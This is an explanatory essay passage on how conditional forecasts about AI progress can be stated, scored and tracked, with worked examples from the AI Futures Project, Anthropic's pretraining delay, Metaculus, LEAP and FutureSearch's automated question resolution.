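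Learned simulators have also passed some tests. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, a system that learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises inside those predictions. Without human examples, it learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, a task that takes many steps. A forecaster who meant "an agent can learn a useful simulator of a complex game" should count the condition as met.

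LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what will happen next rather than every pixel. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested a version called V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in laboratories it had not seen in training. After learning from over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, it picked up and placed objects successfully 65–80% of the time. This shows that the design can plan simple actions, but is far from showing that it is a route to human-level AI.

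So a forecast of the form "human-level AI by 2035 if world models arrive" could already be an unconditional forecast, or its condition could be years from being met. The forecaster can settle this by replacing the phrase with a specific test:

| Meaning | A condition that a stranger could check |
|---|---|
| Representation inside a language model | By the end of 2028, a language model finishes a video game released after its training data ends, using only the screen |
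| Learned simulator | By the end of 2028, a robot that practised only in a learned simulator completes 80% of tasks on a list published in advance |
| LeCun's architecture | By the end of 2028, a JEPA system beats every language model on a physical-reasoning benchmark named in advance |

FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives a 21% chance that "a world model beats frontier LLMs" on a recognised benchmark before 2028. The full rule for judging the forecast is narrower than this headline, so a reader who repeats only the headline changes what was forecast. Under the rule, AMI Labs itself must release the system and compare it with leading language models, either on a widely recognised benchmark or with independent verification. A win by a world model from Google DeepMind would not count.

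FutureSearch also gives about a 40% chance that AMI will release its first public product, model or API by the end of 2027, with a median release date of March 2028. If a benchmark win requires such a release, the 21% forecast implies that AMI's chance of a win given a release in time is roughly 0.21 ÷ 0.4, or a little over 50%. The 21% therefore mostly reflects doubt about whether AMI will release anything by the deadline. A miss at the end of 2027 would be weak evidence that world models are inferior, especially if AMI had released nothing.

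Meeting the benchmark condition could also matter less than it sounds. FutureSearch thinks a win would most likely come in areas where language models are weak, such as planning from video or predicting the results of physical movement. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, describes world models as complementary to language models. If a system with a JEPA component did best at predicting how a stack of boxes will fall, it would meet the condition, but people could still reasonably disagree about whether AI had gained the missing component.

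### Did Anthropic's delay break the "no slowdown" condition?

On 30 November 2026, twenty days after the AI Futures Project published its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. StanislavKrym's title turns the delay into a pause and drops "at least". Dropping "at least" matters more, because Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the run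 further if necessary, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The delay was deliberate. No security incident forced it, and in September Amodei had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. The delay breaks the AI Futures Project's stricter August condition. Whether it breaks the November condition depends on how "substantial" is interpreted.

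Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. They can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead, but research continues during the delay and the company can apply what it learns when the run begins. The forecast is about when SAR arrives, so the relevant measure is how long the delay postpones those capabilities. By that measure, the condition still held at the start of December.

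Anthropic also announced a smaller-sounding measure that could have a larger effect. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving capabilities. The AI Futures Project's model gives these median delays for different kinds of restriction:

| Restriction | Delay to SAR | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
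|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Amodei suggests that a law should require the 60–90-day wait. Lifland stresses that the estimates have wide ranges. They are still useful for setting a threshold, because they show that the number of days a company holds something back is a poor guide to how far the milestone moves.

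A forecaster could define a substantial slowdown as one that delays SAR by at least two months. This definition fits the condition's purpose, but an outsider couldn't check it because nobody can observe when SAR would have arrived without the slowdown. The judge would have to run the forecasters' own model, which didn't predict the acceleration that METR found. Counting days of restriction is cruder, but anyone can do it from public announcements.

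The count should cover more than pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. A company could slow down a great deal this way without postponing any training run. The count should probably also require more than one company to slow down. If Anthropic alone stopped for three months, a rival a few months behind could reach SAR at nearly the original time.

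A deliberate slowdown can also make a condition about scaling false. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. If they did, loss would stop falling because companies had chosen to stop lowering it. That decision would make two conditions false in any forecast that assumed both continued scaling and no slowdown.

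### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

Anthropic's safety policy has a more precise rule for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In Cotra's paraphrase, to meet the threshold the company must "observe or expect" overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

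The words "or expect" let the company trigger the rule with a forecast. Early in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's report, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

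This is sensible in a safety policy, because a company that waits for proof of a doubling may take precautions too late. If it acts earlier and the expected acceleration never arrives, it has only been careful too early.

The same wording causes trouble in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster writes, "If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, SAR will arrive in 2027", and uses Anthropic's announcement to decide whether the condition held. The condition would be true as of 10 November even if progress never doubled, because it would depend on Anthropic's own forecast. Anthropic gave no probability, so "expect" could mean 51% or 95%. The wording also needs a time limit, because a company whose pace is rising steadily can meet the threshold sooner by looking further ahead.

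The observed version is easier to settle, but still not easy. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up extended well below a doubling. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that the data also fitted a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, which would be short of the threshold.

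The requirement about causes is weaker than it may appear, because the company needs only a plausible case that AI is responsible. nostalgebraist makes a plausible case that it isn't. OpenAI's scores began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason, and most people credit reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was about the same size and could be the same change arriving later. Epoch AI likewise finds that reasoning models account for the acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. METR reached a different conclusion, and its access to Anthropic's internal evidence is a good reason to favour its view, but both explanations would pass a test of plausibility.

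Forecasters can borrow the structure of Anthropic's rule, but they should count only an observed speed-up and name the data that show it. They can also ask separately whether Anthropic will declare that it has met its threshold. That question was easy to resolve, and anyone who gave such a declaration a high probability in October deserves credit for predicting what the company would say.

### A completed record for one forecast

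Lifland and colleagues stated the condition on their November forecast that SAR is likely in 2027, so it is a good one to write out in full. The thresholds, dates and judge below are suggestions that the group has not adopted.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome (A) | By 31 December 2027, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has AI that would advance its research faster without any human researchers than the world's best human researchers would without AI |
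| Condition (C) | No substantial deliberate slowdown from 10 November 2026 until A happens or 31 December 2027, whichever comes first |
| Threshold for C | C fails if at least two of the three companies each spend 90 days or more under a restriction adopted for safety or security, by choice or by law. Three kinds count: no pretraining of the next frontier model, no use of the newest model for capabilities research, or a cap on computing power for research. Days that overlap count once |
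| Data source for A | Published assessments by outside evaluators with employee-like access to a company |
| Data source for C | Company statements, securities filings, laws and government orders |
| Dates | Evidence published up to 30 June 2028 counts, if it concerns the period before 2028. The judge decides by 31 July 2028 |
| Judge | METR, if it agrees, excluding staff who have published their own forecast of SAR |
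| If the data stop | If no evaluator has published an assessment by 30 June 2028, three outsiders named in advance decide from public evidence. If they cannot agree on A, the forecast resolves as Ambiguous. If nobody has reported a slowdown, C holds |
| Chance that C holds | 80% |
| Chance of A if C holds | 55% |
| Chance of A if C fails | 25% |

Anthropic's delay uses up 42 of its 90 days. If Anthropic then trained four frontier models and waited 14 days after each, it would reach 98 days. C would still hold unless OpenAI or Google DeepMind also reached 90 days. Because the rule only counts days, it treats a day of delayed pretraining and a day of waiting as equal, although the AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that a day of waiting matters more.

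The period for C ends when A happens because a slowdown in October 2027 can't affect whether SAR arrived in June. Without that clause, a government that reacted to SAR by halting development would cancel a forecast that had already come true.

The probabilities are illustrative. P(A|C) is 55% to fit the forecasters' word "likely", and P(C) is a guess. P(A|not C) is well above zero because 90 days of restrictions might delay SAR by only a month or two, and because companies are most likely to slow down when SAR looks close. The overall forecast is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 25%, or 49%. A reader who thinks the new Congress is likely to impose a long halt can lower both P(C) and P(A|not C).

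The outcome is the hardest part to settle, because the judge has to compare two situations that nobody will observe. No company will dismiss all its researchers to see what happens. Evaluators inside a company could get closer by giving AI agents a set of research projects and comparing the results with earlier human work. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Companies can also withhold results, as Anthropic did with most of METR's best evidence. The record allows the judge to rely on evidence that readers cannot see, if the published decision says so.

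## How can conditional forecasts be scored and tracked?

The usual method for scoring a conditional forecast, once a judge has decided whether the condition held and whether the outcome happened, comes from betting. In 1928 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti considered someone who bets that a coin will land heads if he throws it, and then doesn't throw it. In textbook logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the bettor could claim to have won. De Finetti rejected that claim and gave "if" statements with false conditions a third value, neither true nor false. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces the example to a seven-page typescript and believes it is de Finetti's first written account of a conditional bet.

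### Called-off bets

The bettor wins if the coin lands heads and loses if it lands tails. If nobody throws it, the bet is off and the bettor gets the stake back.

De Finetti also used such bets to work out how a person's probabilities must fit together. Suppose a forecaster thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if training compute keeps growing, and 60 cents is a fair stake on a bet that pays $1 if AI can do X by the end of 2030. The stake is due only if compute keeps growing. Anyone can combine the two by buying six-tenths of a compute ticket for 42 cents. If compute keeps growing, that share pays 60 cents, which covers the stake on the other bet. If compute stops growing, they collect nothing and owe nothing.

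So 42 cents buys a bet that pays $1 if compute grows and AI can do X. A forecaster who would pay 50 cents for the same bet gives the seller a guaranteed profit of 8 cents. De Finetti called a set of probabilities coherent if nobody can exploit it this way, and coherence requires that P(C and A) = P(C) × P(A|C).

Metaculus runs the same kind of bet without money. In its conditional pairs, such as the one about Bing and Alphabet, the condition is the "parent" question and the outcome is the "child". When the parent resolves, Metaculus scores the forecast for the branch that happened and annuls the other. Both questions must exist on the site first, so someone has to write rules for settling the condition before anyone can forecast on the pair.

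Metaculus tested conditional pairs in its *Conditional Cup* (2023), a 14-month tournament with a new pair each week. Entrants forecast both branches of every pair. Metaculus has since allowed the child question to have a number or date as its answer, so a forecaster can give a probability distribution over arrival dates for AI with and without the condition. The parent question must still have a yes-or-no answer.

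Metaculus also annuls ordinary questions when events have overturned one of their assumptions, even if the facts are clear. It says that many of these assumptions are unstated, and advises question authors to write down in advance what happens if one fails. If they don't, an administrator has to decide afterwards which assumptions the question depended on, much as readers do when a forecaster explains away a wrong forecast.

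### The logarithmic score

Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who said 60% scores −0.51 if the event happens and −0.92 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who gave the actual result a 0% chance scores minus infinity.

A simpler rule, which uses the probability itself as the score, would encourage people to exaggerate. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. Under the simple rule, someone who reports the true 17% scores 0.72 on average, while someone who reports 5% scores 0.80. Under the logarithmic rule, the 17% forecast scores better on average, at −0.45 against −0.54. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something they don't believe.

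The logarithmic scoring rule penalizes false certainty heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 points if it doesn't.

A question about whether an AI milestone will be reached by the end of 2030 can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. If Metaculus averaged a forecaster's score over the days the question was open, forecasters could improve their scores by forecasting nearly 100% at first, when only a Yes could end the question, and lowering their forecasts later. To prevent this, Metaculus assigns a score of zero to each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date. This makes the score for a correct forecast look oddly small when the milestone is reached early.

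The logarithmic rule still favours honesty in conditional forecasts, but only weakly when the condition is unlikely, because a forecast is called off if its condition fails. Suppose a forecaster believes that X has a 60% chance if compute keeps growing, but publishes 90% to get attention. If compute does keep growing, the exaggeration lowers the forecaster's score by 0.31 points on average. The forecaster therefore expects to lose 0.22 points if continued growth is 70% likely, but less than 0.02 if it is 5% likely. Dramatic claims about unlikely conditions carry little expected penalty, and nobody will ever check most of them.

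### Scoring all four combinations

A forecaster who also publishes P(C) and P(A|not C) gets a score whatever happens. Say compute has a 70% chance of continuing to grow, and AI has a 60% chance of doing X if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Multiplying these gives a probability for each combination of condition and outcome:

| Result | Probability | Score for the condition | Score for the outcome, given what compute did | Total score |
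|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows, AI can do X | 0.42 | −0.357 | −0.511 | −0.868 |
| Compute grows, AI cannot do X | 0.28 | −0.357 | −0.916 | −1.273 |
| Compute stops, AI can do X | 0.03 | −1.204 | −2.303 | −3.507 |
| Compute stops, AI cannot do X | 0.27 | −1.204 | −0.105 | −1.309 |

The total score splits into two parts because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If compute grows and AI still can't do X, the forecaster scores ln 0.28, or −1.273. This is the sum of ln 0.7, the score for the compute forecast, and ln 0.4, the score for the forecast of whether AI can do X if compute grows.

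Both parts of the score are worth publishing. Suppose a rival gave compute only a 40% chance of growing, and gave X a 30% chance if it did. The rival also put 0.28 (0.4 × 0.7) on compute growing without X happening, and so gets the same total. But the rival was better about AI and worse about compute, and a reader deciding whom to trust about AI should look at that part of the score.

Four-cell scoring also prevents forecasters from avoiding a penalty when the condition fails. A forecaster who gave compute a 95% chance of growing can annul the conditional forecast if growth stops, but still scores −3.0 for the condition. No scoring rule can test the 60% in that case, because nobody finds out what AI would have done had compute kept growing.

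The only remedy is to make many forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 70% for every question in a long independent series, another gives 60%, and 70% is right. It takes about 140 questions, on average, before the results favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1. If the questions are conditional and half the conditions fail, it takes about 280. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Forecasts with deadlines a few months away would help most, although they can all share the same mistake, as the benchmark forecasts for 2025 did.

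### Which conditions are worth tracking?

Nobody can track every assumption behind a date, so it makes sense to track the ones that would change the forecast most. The logarithmic score can measure this. In the running example, the overall chance of X is 45%, and a forecaster who knows nothing more expects to score −0.69. A forecaster who will first learn whether compute kept growing expects to score −0.57, an improvement of 0.12 points. In contrast, learning the answer to a question that is equally likely to move the forecast to 46% or 44% would improve the expected score by only about 0.0002.

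The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large studies of expert forecasts, used this idea to find good questions about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In *Conditional Trees*, its researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters about what would change their minds. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely extinction would be given each possible answer, and the researchers used these conditional forecasts to calculate the value of each question.

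This turns a disagreement about 2100 into questions that people can settle much sooner. But it measures how much the forecasters expect to learn, so if all eight wrongly believe that a benchmark is a warning sign, the benchmark will still get a high value. The group was also small, and it valued questions for only one very distant outcome. The method seems even better suited to a date like 2030, because the forecasters would live to see whether their questions had been informative.

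### Letting a panel decide

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a vote to settle vague conditions. The panel's more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer new questions each month. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. No precise test could cover all of that, so forecasters predict which scenario panelists will say is closest to reality at the end of 2030.

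On average, experts thought that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), which leaves about half for the moderate one. The institute first published these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios. It changed the wording after readers objected, but the original wording had already spread. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave rapid progress "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

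That sentence contains two errors. A scenario can be the closest of three without happening as described, and a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, while thinking it has almost no chance of winning the vote. An expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will could also answer 23%. Anyone using the scenarios as conditions needs to know which of these the experts meant, but the experts weren't asked.

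The large survey of economists described earlier used three similar scenarios, and Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the median growth forecasts for 2050 as 2% with slow progress, 2.8% with moderate and 3.5% with rapid. At most one of these forecasts will ever be scored. If the judges were split between moderate and rapid in 2030, people could still disagree in 2050 about which forecast to score.

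In a later round of LEAP, in spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) states this condition in its text, but its heading gives 2050 as the median date without the condition. Combining the two medians gives only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The experts gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, which makes 60% overall, so the date with an overall chance of 50% falls somewhere in the late 2050s.

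LEAP has the advantage of surveying the same people repeatedly. It asked a question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered the same question, these increases show that respondents changed their minds, which a comparison of two surveys with different respondents can't establish.

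The averages also leave out how much experts disagree and how uncertain each one is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

A yes-or-no question with a distant deadline can also leave out how soon the experts expected the event. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. Under the plain logarithmic rule, that forecast scores −0.51 whether the solution comes in 2026 or in December 2039. Asking the experts for a date as well would make it possible to score those two outcomes differently.

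### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project checks its scenario *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 100% means a measure is on schedule, and 50% means it is progressing half as fast. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at roughly 65%. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised it to about 70–90%.

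The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 51 months, until mid-2029. At 70–90%, superintelligence would come between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029.

But a single pace figure averages very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

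The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate, which gave 58–66%.

In the four-cell example, compute is close to being the condition and ability is the outcome. The scenario was roughly right about how much compute companies would have, but it overestimated what AI would do with it by the end of 2025. A single pace figure combines the two, and the group has good reason to report them separately because it says most of its uncertainty about timelines is about what a given amount of compute will achieve.

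Even the separate grades depend on what progress is measured against. The AI Futures Project had estimated for its scenario how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, but later decided that the estimate was too high. By the end of the year, it thought the speed-up had reached about the level it had originally assumed for the start. The group judged that there had been significant progress, but measured from the original estimate there was hardly any. The choice of comparison also mattered for the length of coding tasks AI could complete. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had originally published, which contained an error.

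Some predictions were impossible to settle. The group's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it had "extremely wide uncertainty" because companies disclose little about training.

Turning a pace into a date also adds the condition that the pace stays the same. The group expected growth in compute and staff to slow. Allowing for that slowdown moved the scenario's final year of rapid progress from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Someone who quotes "65% of the pace" and works out a date has assumed there will be no slowdown, probably without noticing.

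The exercise is still one of the best of its kind, because the group published specific numbers and then graded itself in public when many of them were wrong. It can't measure whether the authors were overconfident, since the story gave no probability for each prediction. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace would be a bad miss for someone who was 95% sure of every number, but unremarkable for someone who had called the story a fast scenario.

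### Consistency checks on language models

Most of these methods require years of waiting, but forecasts can be checked against de Finetti's rule immediately. Language models are well suited to this check because a tester can ask a model each question in a fresh session, without access to its other answers.

The tester asks the model for four probabilities: that compute keeps growing, that X happens if it does, that X happens if it doesn't, and that X happens overall. Suppose the model answers 70%, 60%, 10% and 60%. The first three imply an overall chance of 45%, so the fourth is 15 points too high. The model has given the same answer with the condition and without it, the same mistake a careless newspaper makes when it reports a conditional forecast without its condition.

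Other checks follow the same principle. The chance of X by 2028 can't exceed the chance of X by 2030, and the chance that AI can do every task on a list can't exceed its chance of doing the hardest one. The answers in the survey of AI researchers, which covered 39 tasks, failed that last check.

Consistent forecasts can still be useless. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI could pass the check by answering 50% to all four questions. The check helps find bad answers before anyone relies on them. If a model is given all four questions together, though, it can easily pass by calculating the last answer from the other three.

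There is some evidence that breaking a question into parts makes models' forecasts slightly more accurate. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast questions about news and politics with and without first working through subquestions. Its Brier score, the average squared error, was 0.141 without subquestions and 0.132 with them.

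### Can AI write and settle the questions?

In that study, Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch mainly set out to automate the tedious part of forecasting. They gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts as starting points. The agents searched the web, proposed 14,073 questions and wrote rules for settling each one. Other agents then graded the questions for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could settle them later. The researchers kept only the questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

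Three months later, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. For the 131 questions on which the copies disagreed, the researchers also ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An expert then checked a random 100 and found four mistakes. The researchers estimate that the system settles about 95% of questions correctly and that about 4% of its questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

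Those figures are impressive for models that are now a year old, but the system's record on annulment is less encouraging for conditional forecasts. Three of the 100 questions should have been annulled, and the system caught only one. Gemini on its own would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because it tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. Someone has to notice when the condition of a forecast has failed. An AI judge that made the same mistake would find an answer for A and record a hit or a miss that should not count.

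Better models may no longer have this problem. As a precaution, the register can still make "Did the condition hold?" a separate question that the AI has to answer before looking at the outcome.

### What a public register would need

Several projects already keep records of AI forecasts. Metaculus has pages for public figures that list each prediction with its date, source and related questions, and it prefers original sources to later reports. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) also tracks predictions by forecaster, with 22 each for Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 for Ajeya Cotra. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 made from 2018 to 2025.

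The State of AI Report is unusually open about its misses, but a 48% success rate means little without the probability assigned to each prediction. That rate would be excellent if the predicted events were all unlikely, but poor if they were all nearly certain.

A register of conditional forecasts should keep the condition, the outcome and the probability in separate fields, so that nobody can copy one and forget the others. When a condition changes, the register should add a new version and keep the old one. For example, when the AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 that its forecasts assumed no slowdown, it edited its supplementary materials to match. The edit helped new readers, but anyone checking an older forecast needs the older text.

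For the group's forecasts of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), part of the history might look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Entry | What happened to the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August | Version 1: Kokotajlo gives SAR a 50% chance before 2029, if development goes as fast as technically feasible | Stated |
| 30 September | Quotation of version 1: Kokotajlo's Senate testimony | Missing |
| 10 November | Version 2: SAR likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | Stated, but looser than in version 1 |
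| 18 November | Quotation of version 2: Mowshowitz's article | Kept, in different words |
| 30 November | Event: Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks | Failed for version 1, still holding for version 2 |

The quotations are the most unusual part, and probably the most useful. Each one has a link to the version of the forecast it came from, and a note on whether the writer kept the condition, the probability and the outcome. A reader who finds the Senate testimony could see in a few seconds which condition the 50% depended on. Researchers could also use the links to measure how often conditions get lost, which nobody has yet done for AI forecasts. Language models could search for new quotations cheaply, and a person could confirm any finding that a writer had left out one of the three parts.

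Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) distinguishes the day Metaculus recorded a resolution or annulment from the day of the event itself. A register should make the same distinction for conditions. If a slowdown began in May 2027 and SAR arrived in June, the condition failed first, even if the judge didn't learn about either until the autumn.

Old forecasts also need a way to expire. Metaculus lets people reaffirm a forecast they still believe or withdraw one they don't, and it keeps their scores for the time the forecast stood. Outside such platforms, if an executive said "2027" two years ago and has said nothing since, nobody can tell whether they still think so. The maintainers of a register could write to forecasters every six months and mark an entry as "not reaffirmed" if they get no reply.

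### Cost, disputes and judges

In the FutureSearch study, a careful person with AI help took 13 minutes on average to settle an ordinary question. Finding out how fast AI is improving inside a company takes far longer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took around 1,100 hours, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. One person could settle about 5,000 questions of the FutureSearch kind in that time. A register could therefore follow thousands of public claims but properly investigate only a handful of them.

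Those few will also cause the most arguments. Metaculus treats a question's written rules much like a contract, and sets a higher bar for complaints about unclear wording if nobody raised them while the question was open. This discourages people from waiting until they have lost to complain about an ambiguity. Metaculus will correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong. For the questions it considers most important, it can name a person or small group in advance as a "Resolution Council", whose decision is binding.

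No one is an ideal member of such a council for AI. Forecasters who grade themselves know the subject, but they have a reputation to protect. A vote of experts, as in LEAP, is harder for one group to control, but it measures what experts believe, and many of them will have made forecasts on the same question. Outside evaluators have the best evidence, but some of their staff publish forecasts too. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, which would rule out AI companies. A sensible compromise is to let AI agents settle routine questions, send every possible annulment to a person, and keep a named council of evaluators and outsiders for the rest.

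A council can't judge evidence it hasn't seen, and METR had to withhold much of what it learned at Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share measures of how far AI has automated their research, because rivals and regulators would read them too.

Missing evidence leaves some forecasts unresolved and can also bias the ones that resolve. Suppose a forecaster gives X a 45% chance. If a company achieves X, it will probably announce it, so the question has a 90% chance of resolving Yes. If no company achieves X, there may be no public proof of that, so the question has only a 20% chance of resolving No. In the remaining cases, the judge declares the question ambiguous and nobody gets a score. Among the questions that are scored, 79% will then resolve Yes (0.405 ÷ 0.515). Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster can therefore expect a better score for saying 79%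 than for reporting their actual belief of 45%.

Metaculus warns against questions like this, which have a clear route to one answer but not to the other. The simplest fix is to resolve the question as No unless someone has shown by a fixed date that X happened. The title should then say that the question is about whether X will be publicly demonstrated. It would be better for companies to report a few agreed measures on a fixed schedule, whether the news is good or bad. Sarma and colleagues suggest that they could do this through voluntary commitments or agreements that governments help to arrange.
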